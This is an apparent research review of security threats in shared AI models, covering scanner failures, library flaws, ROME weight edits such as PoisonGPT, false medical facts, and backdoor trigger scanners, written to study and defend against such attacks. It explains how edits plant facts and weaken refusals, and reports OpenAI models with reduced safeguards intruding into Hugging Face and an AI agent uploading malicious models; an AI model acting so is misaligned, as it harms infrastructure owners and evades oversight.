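ModelShield takes about 12 seconds to scan a typical model, and one copy can process nearly 4,900 models a day. A hub that receives thousands of new models daily would need only a few machines. ModelShield's main weakness is that it detects only what happens during the test. Malicious code may escape detection if it is set to run a day later or only on a particular company's server.

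Behaviour monitoring has also caught an attack on Hugging Face itself. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines, and the intruder then entered several internal systems. According to *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security firm Sysdig, quoted by Mascellino, credited the detection to monitoring for unusual activity inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

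### Hugging Face's scanners under test

The tests described so far used copies of scanners on the researchers' own machines. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) instead uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face with the company's permission and recorded the labels a visitor would see.

The files exploited six flaws that the team had discovered in two supposedly safe ways of loading models. One was the "safe mode" in Keras, which should stop a model from running hidden code. The other was Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a secure alternative to pickle for models made with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The flaws had been public for several weeks before the test. The team also uploaded Keras models that had either a malicious Lambda layer, a Lambda layer that did nothing, or no Lambda layer.

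ClamAV reported "No issue" for every file, as one might expect from a general antivirus program. PickleScan labeled every file "not a pickle", including a malicious pickle. The other two scanners did better, but not consistently.

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Keras flaw | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Second Keras flaw | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
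| Third Keras flaw (malicious Lambda layer, old format) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, new format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| First and second Skops flaws (two files) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Third Skops flaw | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer (two files) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer (two files) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

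Hugging Face labelled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and gave one no final label. It also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe". The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, and the researchers deliberately chose unusual attacks.

The two "Safe" labels resulted from how the hub combines scanner results. It displays the most severe label from any scanner. None of the scanners supported Skops, so none raised a warning, and the hub treated the lack of warnings as a clean result. A visitor would reasonably conclude that a scanner had checked the file. Hugging Face could correct this without improving any scanner, by displaying "not checked" when no scanner supports a format.

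Under the same rule, one scanner's false alarm is enough to make the hub's final label wrong. This happened when JFrog labelled the harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe" and described them as containing malicious code, although they did nothing. JFrog's advertised advantage is that its scanner analyses what such code would do, so it should have got this simple case right.

Protect AI's scanner detected the first Keras flaw using a rule that Hugging Face had announced after the flaw became public. JFrog's scanner missed that flaw and never returned a verdict on the second, even though a JFrog researcher had independently reported part of the second flaw. A company's researchers may know about an attack well before its scanner can detect it.

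Digregorio and colleagues also reported the six flaws to the software's developers, who fixed them all. Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for protection, but the Keras developers still strengthened it.

### Flaws in the loading libraries

Many users rely on the trust_remote_code setting as well as on scanners. In 2026, researchers found several ways to bypass the setting in Hugging Face's libraries.

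Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw the firm found in the transformers library. One entry in a model's settings file could make the library download code from another repository and run it, even with trust_remote_code off. The settings file contained no code, so a scanner that inspected only the model's repository would have had little to find.

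The flaw affected only users of versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x who had installed an optional package called kernels. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is more convincing, because the firm identified the change in 4.56.0 that introduced the problem.

Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of affected versions during the roughly six months before the fix. The number of people at risk was probably a small fraction of that, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and automated systems download the same library repeatedly.

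Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February through huntr, a site that pays for such reports. After huntr's automated system wrongly closed the report as a duplicate, Pluto contacted Hugging Face directly. The company released a fix on 4 March. The public record of the flaw appeared 81 days later, on 24 May. Until then, the only public notice was a brief mention among routine changes in the release notes. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly downloads were still of affected versions.

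Of the diffusers flaws mentioned earlier, Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of the security firm Zafran found two, and a GitHub user called Vancir found three related ones. The library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in another, so an attacker could make the second step load code that the first had not checked. Zafran reported its two findings on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version on 30 April. Zaban and Shani also found a similar weakness in transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged.

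Vancir may be an independent contributor, and so the closest example here to an ordinary user. But finding flaws like these takes a skilled programmer, and Vancir was examining the library's code rather than noticing something odd about a model. Neither Pluto nor Zafran describes a criminal attack that used the flaws it found.

Fixing a library can protect users against every upload that exploits the same flaw, whereas a new scanner rule may catch only some of them. But the fix helps only people who install it, while a hub can update its scanner for everyone at once.

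### False alarms at the scale of a hub

A false positive rate that looks tolerable in a laboratory can produce more false alarms than a hub can handle, because almost all uploads are harmless. MalHug found about 13 malicious models per 100,000. If a scanner examined 100,000 models and caught all 13, a false positive rate of 25.4% would mean that it also flagged about 25,400 harmless models, and only about one alert in 1,950 would be real. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, it would raise about 700 false alarms, and about one alert in 55 would be real.

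If each alert took five minutes to check, the first scanner's alerts would take more than 2,100 hours, over a year of work for one full-time employee. The second scanner's would take about 60 hours.

The calculation assumes that every model contains a pickle the scanner can read. Only about half of the models in the MalHug survey used pickle, and applying that share would cut the false alarms to about 12,700 and 350. The calculation also uses MalHug's count as the true number of malicious models, although MalHug probably missed some. ModelShield found 39 per 100,000, or about two counting only real-world malware.

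The least realistic assumption is that the test samples resemble typical uploads. The 25.4% comes from files that Hugging Face had failed to label or had wrongly labeled "unsafe". Among the popular files that Hugging Face did label, 21 of 8,859 were labeled "unsafe", which would mean about 240 per 100,000, and another 34% were labeled "caution". How much work PickleScan creates for the hub therefore depends mostly on whether anyone is expected to act on a "caution" label.

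Ali and Case's check of 10,000 real uploads better reflects ordinary conditions. Four scanners together raised 557 false alarms, or about 5,600 per 100,000 uploads, and one alert in 71 was real. That rate is far below 25,400 per 100,000, perhaps because many of the uploads used formats such as safetensors that contain no pickle. It is still too many alarms for users to check.

These estimates differ by a factor of about 100, but false alarms greatly outnumber malicious models in all of them. Even 240 false alarms would mean about 18 for each of MalHug's 13 malicious models. Users who learn that nearly all warnings are false will sensibly start to ignore them, including the rare correct ones.

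A hub could reduce the problem by using a fast scanner first and then a more careful one on the models it flags. DITTO took about four seconds per model on a laptop, so it could examine 25,400 flagged models in about 30 hours. Computing time is therefore not a good reason to leave users to sort through the flagged models. The first scanner would still need a low miss rate, because the second would not check the models that the first had passed.

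### Repairs and deterrence

Hugging Face and the scanner companies could fairly reply that an imperfect scanner is still useful because it can stop crude attacks, force attackers to work harder, and improve each time someone reports a failure.

Good evidence supports the repairs. Hugging Face changed PickleScan after ReversingLabs reported the damaged pickles in 2025, and Protect AI's rule for the first Keras flaw worked when researchers tested it. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it could read in DITTO's benchmark. Most of those files came from earlier research and used known methods. An attacker who copied an old example unchanged would probably fail.

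But each of those repairs began with a discovery by someone outside the hub, and anyone who loaded an affected model before then had no protection. It is also unclear whether crude attacks always fail. PickleScan missed 18 of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's scan, although at least some of those used functions missing from its list or formats it could not read. Researchers have also found many ways to disguise malicious code. In Ali and Case's test, ModelShield detected all 29 published examples, but none of the four conventional scanners did.

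Deterrence is harder to assess because nobody can count the attackers who gave up. The 2026 cases suggest that some changed their method instead. The false Qwen2 campaign used ordinary Python scripts, and November's AI agent left malicious pickles out of its last model. Better pickle scanning would not have stopped either upload. To stop them, a hub would need to analyse the Python files in a repository as carefully as the weights, or run them in isolation before users do.

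## Experiments with altered weights

Analysing a repository's Python files or running them in isolation would not reveal a false fact stored in a model's weights. Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where AI models come from, demonstrated this in July 2023 with PoisonGPT, which it published under the misspelt name "EleuterAI". Researchers have since made similar edits to thousands of other facts and tested several ways of finding them.

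### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They reported that it answered other questions normally, and they uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face. Their company, Mithril, wrote on the model's page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but did not disclose the false fact, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023).

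Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly announced what it had done. Neither Mithril nor Vice mentions an earlier report by a user or the hub's staff, so the uploader itself revealed the tampering. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not told the company about its plan.

The model had a little over 40 downloads. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. If so, PoisonGPT hardly tested whether users would notice a false fact, because all or nearly all of them already knew about the edit. It is also unclear how long the model was online before the announcement.

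Mithril had a commercial interest in the result, and its article invited readers to join the waiting list for AICert, its forthcoming provenance tool. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, called Mithril's framing an advertisement but agreed that existing ways of examining models can miss important parts of their behaviour. Mithril moved the model to an account in its own name, where others could test it, and built a demonstration app, *poisongpt*, which later stopped working.

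### How a rank-one edit works

Mithril made the edit with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study how language models store facts. They did not intend it as a practical tool for updating models, and they warned that people could use it to add misinformation.

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer includes a large matrix, or grid, of weights, which Meng and colleagues treat as a memory that pairs keys with values. Each key is a list of numbers representing a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives the value, a second list of numbers, representing what the model has stored about that subject. Later layers use the value to choose the next word.

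To change a fact, ROME first finds the subject's key. It places the subject after about 50 short random texts, runs each through the model and averages the results. It then searches for a new value that produces the desired answer without greatly changing the model's general description of the subject. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key leads to the new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

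Here W is the original matrix, W′ the edited one, k the key and v* the new value. The term v* − Wk is the difference between the new value and the current one. The matrix C summarises the keys the model produces for ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose keys and values have two numbers each and W returns every key unchanged. The key (1, 1) therefore gives the value (1, 1), but the attacker wants it to give (6, 11). Suppose also that ordinary text produces keys mostly along the first direction, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

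C⁻¹k is then (0.25, 1), and multiplying it by k gives 1.25. The gap between the values is (5, 10), so Λ is (4, 8). ROME adds the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (2, 8) to W. The edited matrix has rows (2, 4) and (2, 9) and turns (1, 1) into (6, 11), as intended. The second row of the added matrix is twice the first. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row has rank one, which gives the method its name.

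The edit affects other keys unequally. The value for (1, 0), which lies in the common direction, moves by (1, 2), while the value for (0, 1) moves by (4, 8) and the value for (4, −1) does not change. Without C, the value for (1, 0) would move by (2.5, 5), two and a half times as far. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise describes C as steering the change away from directions in which the model already has many keys. Keys in a real model have thousands of numbers, so most of them have little in common with the edited one.

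The method works well on GPT-J, the model that Mithril used. Before an edit, GPT-J assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 16.3% of Meng and colleagues' test cases. After the edit, it did so in 99.9% of them, and in 99.1% with reworded questions.

### Why a general benchmark barely changes

Most benchmarks would not include a question about who first landed on the moon. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions did, an edit that made the model get only that question wrong would lower its score by 0.1 percentage points. This is too small to distinguish from chance, because a model that answers half the questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.6 points on a test of this size.

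Mithril's main evidence that PoisonGPT was hard to detect was that its accuracy on ToxiGen differed from the original model's by 0.1 percentage points. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements about groups of people. It does not test knowledge of history, so a model could be wrong about every space mission and still get the same score. The result shows that the edit did little damage to an unrelated ability and that a hub using ToxiGen as its only test would have accepted the model, but not that a test of factual knowledge would have missed the edit.

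Meng and colleagues had already concluded that unrelated questions are not a sensitive measure of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, answered 24.2% of unrelated questions correctly both before and after an edit. When they asked GPT-J about closely related subjects, its score fell from 83.0% to 78.9%.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found much larger side effects. After ROME edits to a version of Llama 3, scores on two general question-answering benchmarks fell by only about one point each, but the model kept its original answer on only 41.7% of the questions that the edits should not have affected. Part of the difference from the earlier study probably comes from the scoring. Meng and colleagues required only that the true answer remain more likely than the false one, while Mao and colleagues required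 the model to still give its original answer. By the stricter standard, ROME changes considerably more unrelated answers than Mithril's article suggests.

Some edits also damage a model's general performance. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured this damage using perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. Single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and to more than a million in extreme cases. The average for a small Llama 3.2 model rose only from 9.46 to 9.59. An attacker could discard a badly damaged model and try again, so these averages probably overstate the damage in edited models uploaded to a hub.

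### False medical facts

The same formula can insert more harmful errors than a wrong name in a history answer. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used it to insert false medical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. They tested 1,025 such statements on open models with six to eight billion weights, changing about 1.1% of the weights. They wrote the test questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a doctor who checked a sample of 50 found 47 fully consistent with the intended statements.

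The edits made the false answers more likely and the true ones less likely, even when the researchers reworded the questions. The models' perplexity did not change, and Han and colleagues concluded that such attacks are hard to detect. This conclusion is reasonable for anyone relying on general tests, but the researchers do not report asking doctors or other users to look for the false facts, so the study does not measure how often people would notice them.

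Another of their experiments suggests that a suitable test could reveal tampering. They wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to edit Llama 3. The altered model's answers differed from the original's on 36% of the questions. A hospital that compared the two models on this exam would see that something was wrong, but it would have been lucky to choose the questions the researchers had targeted.

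Han and colleagues also weakened Llama 3's refusal to answer harmful requests. Altering one layer raised the success rate of such requests on a standard benchmark from 2% to 58%. This change should be much easier to detect than a false drug dose, because it affects many answers and a tester does not have to guess which fact the attacker chose.

### Comparing an upload with the official model

The simplest check is to compare the hash of an uploaded file with that of the official release, as Han and colleagues suggest. Any edit to the weights would change the hash, whatever the false fact and whichever method the attacker used. Anyone who expected an exact copy of GPT-J could have rejected PoisonGPT this way without prompting it.

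A model file's hash can change without tampering. Saving the same weights in another file format changes it, as does compressing the model to run on a smaller computer. Fine-tuning, or training a model further for a particular purpose, changes the weights themselves. Hubs host many such versions, and there is no official file to compare them with. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the check would need a dedicated tracking system and that nobody had validated it at scale.

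They also mention hashing only a subset of the weights, but this could miss a rank-one edit that lies entirely outside that subset. Hugging Face could compare the hashes it already computes for VirusTotal with those in official repositories and mark exact copies, which would at least tell users which uploads need no further comparison.

If the hashes differ, an investigator can subtract the original weights from the uploaded ones. After a single ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where every row is a multiple of the same row, like (1, 4) and (2, 8) in the example above. Ordinary training is very unlikely to leave this pattern. Some fine-tuning methods also make low-rank changes, but usually in many layers.

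Subtraction requires the original model and works best if nobody has trained or compressed the upload since the edit. Compression adds a small rounding error to almost every weight. Fine-tuning can change every layer, so the edit may be only a small part of the difference. This matters especially for medical models, which developers often make by fine-tuning a general model. An attacker can also insert the misinformation by fine-tuning, as in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, which may leave no isolated edit to find.

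Even with a clear result, the investigator cannot tell which fact was changed or why. Someone who used ROME to update the name of the German chancellor would leave the same kind of trace as Mithril did.

### Finding an edit without the original

Investigators do not always have the original weights, so Youssef, Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of an edit in the altered matrix alone (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025). They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by strength. ROME makes the false answer so prominent that the strongest few components tend to contain most of the edit. Removing them can restore the original answer, which the rest of the matrix still stores.

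They also trained models on 600 known edits to infer the false answer from the altered matrix. The following results are for ROME edits that each changed one fact.

| Model | False answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | 91.2% | 62.9% |

The restoration figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used their knowledge of the original answers to choose the best number of components to remove for each model. Someone examining an unfamiliar upload would not have those answers.

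Youssef and colleagues also found two ways to tell whether a matrix has been edited. One is to remove different numbers of components and count how many different continuations the model gives for the same text. The average was 1.37 for unedited GPT-J and 2.46 for edited GPT-J. The other is to measure how similar the rows of the matrix are, since in GPT-J most of the added rows point the same way. An edit could increase this similarity more than 25-fold. Either test might well have exposed PoisonGPT, which was an edited GPT-J, although Youssef and colleagues used their own edits, not Mithril's.

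The signs are weaker in newer models. Editing Llama 3 did not noticeably increase the similarity of its rows, and the number of different continuations rose only from 1.36 to 1.84. AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method, makes the false answer less prominent, and the trained models identified that answer less than 3% of the time when this method was used. Mao and colleagues used a different kind of detector, a small program trained on models' outputs and internal activity. It recognised ROME edits accurately but did not work well on editing methods absent from its training.

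Holmov and colleagues investigated why the original answer so often survives. They looked for a set of weights that would undo any edit when switched off. In GPT-2 XL, switching off 10% of the weights in the edited layer reversed 82% of the ROME edits not used to choose the set. On Qwen2.5 the figure was 68%. They concluded that an edit adds a strong signal that draws the attention of later layers and drowns out the true fact without erasing it.

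Editing a model can greatly raise the probability it assigns to the altered answers. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5%, but gave the false answers 87% after a ROME edit. A tester could therefore look for answers with unusually high probabilities, at least in that model. In Llama 3.2, the probabilities were far lower and the difference was much less clear.

Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic about repair, and consider edits to weights difficult to reverse without the original model. The Qwen2.5 results partly support this view, since more than a third of the answers were not restored. But most people who discover an edit in a supposed copy of GPT-J can delete the copy and download the genuine model. Repair is more useful if the altered model also contains improvements worth keeping. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*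 (2026) describes a way to remove chosen edits and preserve others, but a separate detector must first identify the harmful ones.

### Asking the right questions

A user who cannot analyse weights can still question the model, but it is hard to know what to ask. If a model can answer a million factual questions and an attacker has changed one answer, a tester who asks 10,000 of them at random has a 1% chance of including the changed one. Edits often change related answers too, which improves the odds, but the tester has to recognise those answers as wrong or compare them with the original model's.

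An organisation can do much better by testing the model on the facts the organisation depends on. A hospital could check whether the model gives the correct maximum doses for the drugs the hospital uses most. This would rule out some of the most dangerous false facts, though the model could still contain others.

The effect of an edit can also depend on how a prompt is worded. *But is it really in Rome* describes informal experiments, mostly on GPT-2, in which an edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when a prompt named the tower. But when asked about a famous tower in Rome, without the name, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and it still mentioned the Eiffel Tower when prompted about Paris. After another edit, the model gave a false answer about where cheese comes from, but not about "fromage", the French word for it.

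Mao and colleagues measured the same weakness in Llama 3. When they referred to the subject of a ROME edit in a related way, such as by another name, the model gave the false answer 58% of the time, compared with 99% when they asked the direct question. Testers should therefore ask about important subjects by their usual names, and in more than one way. PoisonGPT might have named Gagarin as the first man on the moon and still described Neil Armstrong's moonwalk correctly. Such a contradiction is a useful warning sign, though unaltered language models contradict themselves too.

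### Signatures and proof of origin

A digital signature lets a user check a file without finding the official copy. The publisher combines the file's hash with a secret key, and the user's software verifies the result with a matching public key. Changing even one weight makes the signature invalid. Signatures would be particularly useful for copies on other hubs or on a company's own servers.

A signature identifies the holder of a key but doesn't show that the publisher is honest. Mithril could have validly signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", and users would still have had to notice the missing "h". Signatures also give no protection if the publisher altered the model before signing it, or if an attacker steals the key. They help only people whose software checks them and rejects files that fail the check.

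AICert was meant to tie a model's weights to the data and code used to train it. Huynh and Hardouin argue that publishing the data and code is not enough, because small random differences between computers make it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and repeating the training of a large model often costs too much. A cryptographic record made during training would avoid the need to repeat it. An edited model would have no valid record, though a model trained on false medical advice could still have one. Mithril's article does not include a test of AICert.

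Han and colleagues propose keeping a permanent record of every change to a medical model and requiring automated medical tests and approval by several clinicians before an update is accepted. The record would make it harder to edit the model secretly after approval. The clinicians would still have to choose the right questions, and small developers might be unable to find enough clinicians.

### Scanners for hidden triggers

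Some altered models behave normally until a prompt contains a secret word or phrase, known as a trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for such models. The underlying paper, listed in Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), concerns "sleeper agent" backdoors, in which a model learns to respond to the trigger during training.

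The scanner does not need to know the trigger in advance. According to the news aggregator page Particle.news' *Microsoft Releases Scanner to Detect Backdoored Open-Weight LLMs*, these models tend to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples they memorised in training. The scanner extracts such fragments and ranks the pieces most likely to be triggers. It also looks for a distinctive pattern in the model's attention, and relies on the fact that an incomplete or slightly wrong trigger often works too. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with about 270 million to 14 billion weights, so its performance on the largest open models is uncertain.

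AI News notes that the scanner needs the model's weights and tokenizer, which a hub normally has. The scanner cannot repair a model or guarantee that one is safe. Microsoft reported a low false positive rate, according to The Hacker News, but a hub would need to know the exact rate because harmless models far outnumber malicious ones.

The scanner would probably not detect an edit like PoisonGPT's. ROME changes the weights with a formula instead of training the model on poisoned examples, so the scanner may have nothing to extract. The edited model also gives its false answer in response to an ordinary question rather than a secret phrase. The unusual attention that Holmov and colleagues found in edited models might set off one of the scanner's signals, but this needs testing.

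Trigger scanners are difficult to build even for the attacks they target. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that recovering the trigger was hard even in simple models built for research. But it also reports that crude backdoors often damaged the models so much that nobody would want to use them. The backdoored models also became easier to trick into answering harmful requests, which a standard safety test could reveal.

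### Why there may be no known case

Nobody appears to have publicly identified a covertly edited model in real use on a hub. Youssef and colleagues write that malicious editing often uses ROME, but the examples they cite are research demonstrations. PoisonGPT was also a demonstration. The malicious uploads that security firms have described relied on code or altered chat templates.

Models altered to state false facts may be rare. An attacker can sell a stolen password or mine cryptocurrency immediately, but can profit from a false fact only in special circumstances, such as when it persuades doctors to prescribe a particular drug. The attacker must also persuade people to use the altered model for that purpose and keep using it, and there are easier ways to spread misinformation.

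Models with maliciously altered weights may also exist undetected. Neither Hugging Face's file scans nor the MalHug and malspark surveys checked for altered weights. A user who notices a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, because all language models make them. A false answer about a drug dose looks the same whether or not someone planted it, whereas malware can leave behind a suspicious program or network connection.

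How much the lack of reports proves therefore depends on the chance of discovery. Nobody has measured that chance, but suppose, for illustration, that each edited model has a 1% chance that somebody will find and report it. With ten such models on a hub, there would be about a 90% chance of no reports at all. With 1,000, at least one report would be almost certain. But if the chance of discovery were 0.01% for each model, even 1,000 of them would leave about a 90% chance of no reports.

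*I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, an anonymous and unverified account, suggests that the chance of a harmful upload being caught may be low. The uploader claims to have published a dataset with harmful programming examples in October 2025 and to have counted 2,400 downloads over the next six months. The uploader also says that Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours of being told about it in April 2026. If the account is true, no one else had got the dataset removed by then, although people could read its examples, which they can't do with a model's weights.

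Hugging Face could make the lack of reports more informative by comparing every upload presented as an unmodified copy with the official weights. It already stores both sets of files, and converting them to a common format first would avoid most false alarms. If it found no unexplained differences, that would be good evidence that such uploads are rarely edited. Fine-tuned models have no official version to match, so to check them researchers would first need a detector that works on newer models and on editing methods that were not used to develop it.

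## Evidence on what ordinary users notice and report

Public code gives some idea of what people do with models that a scanner has flagged. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 flagged models collected from Protect AI's database. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in other people's code, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. A separate search of Hugging Face apps found 657 of the models.

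Protect AI flags models for what their files could do, so a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Of the flagged models, the one with the most mentions, 976, is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software. The one developers had most often adapted into new models was YOLO11, which Qin and colleagues considered harmless.

The totals don't show that anyone ignored a warning. Some developers may have chosen a model before Protect AI flagged it, and a program that loads a model does not display the database's warning. The study also has no count for comparable unflagged models, so it cannot show whether warnings discourage people from using a model.

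### How developers load flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues also examined what the code does with a flagged model's name. They converted 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories into graphs that trace the name through each program. They then searched for the most frequent structures in these graphs and merged duplicates, which left 195 patterns.

In the simplest patterns, the code passes the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model. In others, the code stores the name in a variable, passes it to a function the developer wrote, or checks a condition before loading the model, such as whether the computer already has a copy. None of the patterns compares the file with a known hash or checks who published it.

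This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but it doesn't prove that nobody makes them. A search for the most frequent patterns could easily miss a precaution that one project in a hundred takes. The researchers also deleted most text values from the graphs before searching. The identifier that pins a model to one version is a text value, so the search probably could not detect pinning.

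The researchers then counted 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its listed weakness. Of these, 533 involved files such as pickles that can run code when loaded. In 272 of the 533, the developer had used a loading function for which they identified no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had either switched off a safety setting or not specified it.

Not mentioning a setting is often harmless, because recent versions of PyTorch restrict pickles by default and Keras turns on safe mode by default. The 553 places that didn't mention a setting therefore probably include many where a malicious file would have failed on an up-to-date computer. The 48 places where developers had turned on trust_remote_code are clearer, because someone had to type that setting.

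Many people who run these programs do not know which models are inside. The sentiment classifier with 655,000 downloads appears in 449 GitHub repositories. One belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating routine tasks, which ships as a ready-to-run package. Someone who installs Activepieces has not chosen the classifier or visited its page, and has little chance of noticing a problem with it.

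### What developers write about trust_remote_code

To learn developers' views, Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the forums of two hubs for discussions of trust_remote_code and PyTorch Hub's equivalent setting. They kept 612 substantive discussions, about 85% of which were GitHub issues and pull requests, where people report software faults or propose changes. The sample therefore represents people who build and repair software better than people who only download models.

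Some of these developers understood the danger. They worried about hidden malicious code, cited their employers' security rules or refused to turn the setting on. A few workarounds involved downloading a model's files and editing them by hand, which at least requires someone to open them.

Other users misunderstood the setting. Some thought it only let the library read the model's metadata, when it lets the repository's code run. Some confused it with pinning a version. Users with either misunderstanding have no reason to read the Python files before enabling the setting.

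The researchers also found many complaints about practical problems, such as models that failed to load, unclear error messages and hosting services that did not support the setting. The written analysis does not give the number of posts on each theme, so it cannot show whether developers were more concerned about security or convenience. Forum posts would be a poor measure of this anyway, because people usually write when something breaks, and victims are unlikely to report a malicious model that loads correctly.

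A competent programmer could often look through an unfamiliar model's custom code before loading the model. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Across the five hubs they studied, roughly 46,000 repositories contained 67,009 Python files that could run during loading, an average of one or two each. However, an attacker can disguise a harmful line among hundreds of ordinary ones.

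### How safety labels affect users' caution

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people about loading shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 62 respondents, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the results cover only those 53. Most worked in machine learning, and nine were cybersecurity specialists.

The participants rated how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code that differed in one setting. With Keras's safe mode off, the average rating was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 of the 53 participants worried that the model could run arbitrary code. With safe mode on, the average rose to 7.8 and eight were worried. The equivalent PyTorch setting raised the average less, from 5.9 to 7.0.

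A change of this size is unlikely to be chance. Some extra confidence was justified because the settings do block some attacks, but the same researchers had found ways around Keras's safe mode, so the participants' confidence was partly misplaced. The word "safe" in the setting's name may have contributed to that confidence. PyTorch's setting, "weights_only", is named for what it does and inspired less confidence.

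The survey also asked about hubs that scan uploads, giving Hugging Face as an example. Of the 53 respondents, 39 (74%) said scanning would make them more comfortable loading a model. If people inspect models less carefully because they trust the scanners, adding scanners could weaken the check that users provide. The survey did not test this, since it measured how people felt and not what they did. The researchers also recruited through social media and their own contacts, and they describe the results as indicative only.

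Practitioners probably overlook dangerous code more from inattention than from lack of knowledge. When shown a piece of code and asked about it, most can see the danger, and 83% did so with safe mode off. But nobody asks them in ordinary work, and the recurring patterns in public code contain no checks.

### Users who reported malicious uploads

No dated public record from 2026 clearly shows an ordinary user identifying a malicious model before a security firm or researcher did. The best candidate is the Reddit user who reported the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, whom tokenfeed names as charles25565. Comparing the timestamp of the original Reddit post with the time of HiddenLayer's report to Hugging Face could settle who was first.

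Even if HiddenLayer was first, charles25565's report is evidence that a member of the public can inspect an upload, recognise malware and report it. The repository was unusually easy to judge because it contained a readable script and could be compared with OpenAI's genuine page.

The 2024 user reports about star23's model are stronger evidence in one respect, because JFrog's account does not mention an earlier report by a firm. But those users may only have seen a warning label.

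Other apparent successes, such as those of halaali198 and Düzgün, involved specialists with automated scanners. These specialists could be counted as part of the "community" because they are outsiders who report for free, but their findings do not show that the ordinary people who download models notice much.

In two of the November 2026 cases, users had little time to notice anything. Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's repositories on the day of the first upload, and Düzgün published the findings about the Mir2k models a day after the models' replies began to include a visible command. The lack of earlier user reports is therefore weak evidence about what users notice.

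The false Qwen2 campaign is a better test because it lasted for weeks and its most popular repository contained no language model. At the invented rate used earlier, one report per 2,000 downloaders, that repository's 28,412 downloads would have produced about 14 reports if each came from a different person. Yet Antipov credits Pluto Security with uncovering the campaign. Users may have made some of the complaints that led to the removals. Automated servers probably also made many of the downloads, and they would not have reported the lack of a working model to Hugging Face.

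HiddenLayer also mentions no user report about the six anthfu repositories, which it found using data it collects about the hub. They had been online for 13 days, but perhaps almost nobody had tried them.

### What happens to a user's report

According to Hugging Face's moderation documentation, visitors can report a repository from a menu on its page. They choose a reason and write a description, and the report opens as a public discussion in the repository. People who find a security problem can also write to the company's security team.

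Posting a warning in a repository's public discussion lets later visitors who open the discussion see it, but also lets the attacker know that somebody has noticed. When Hugging Face disables a repository, its discussions normally disappear from public view too, so a successful report can leave less evidence than a rejected one.

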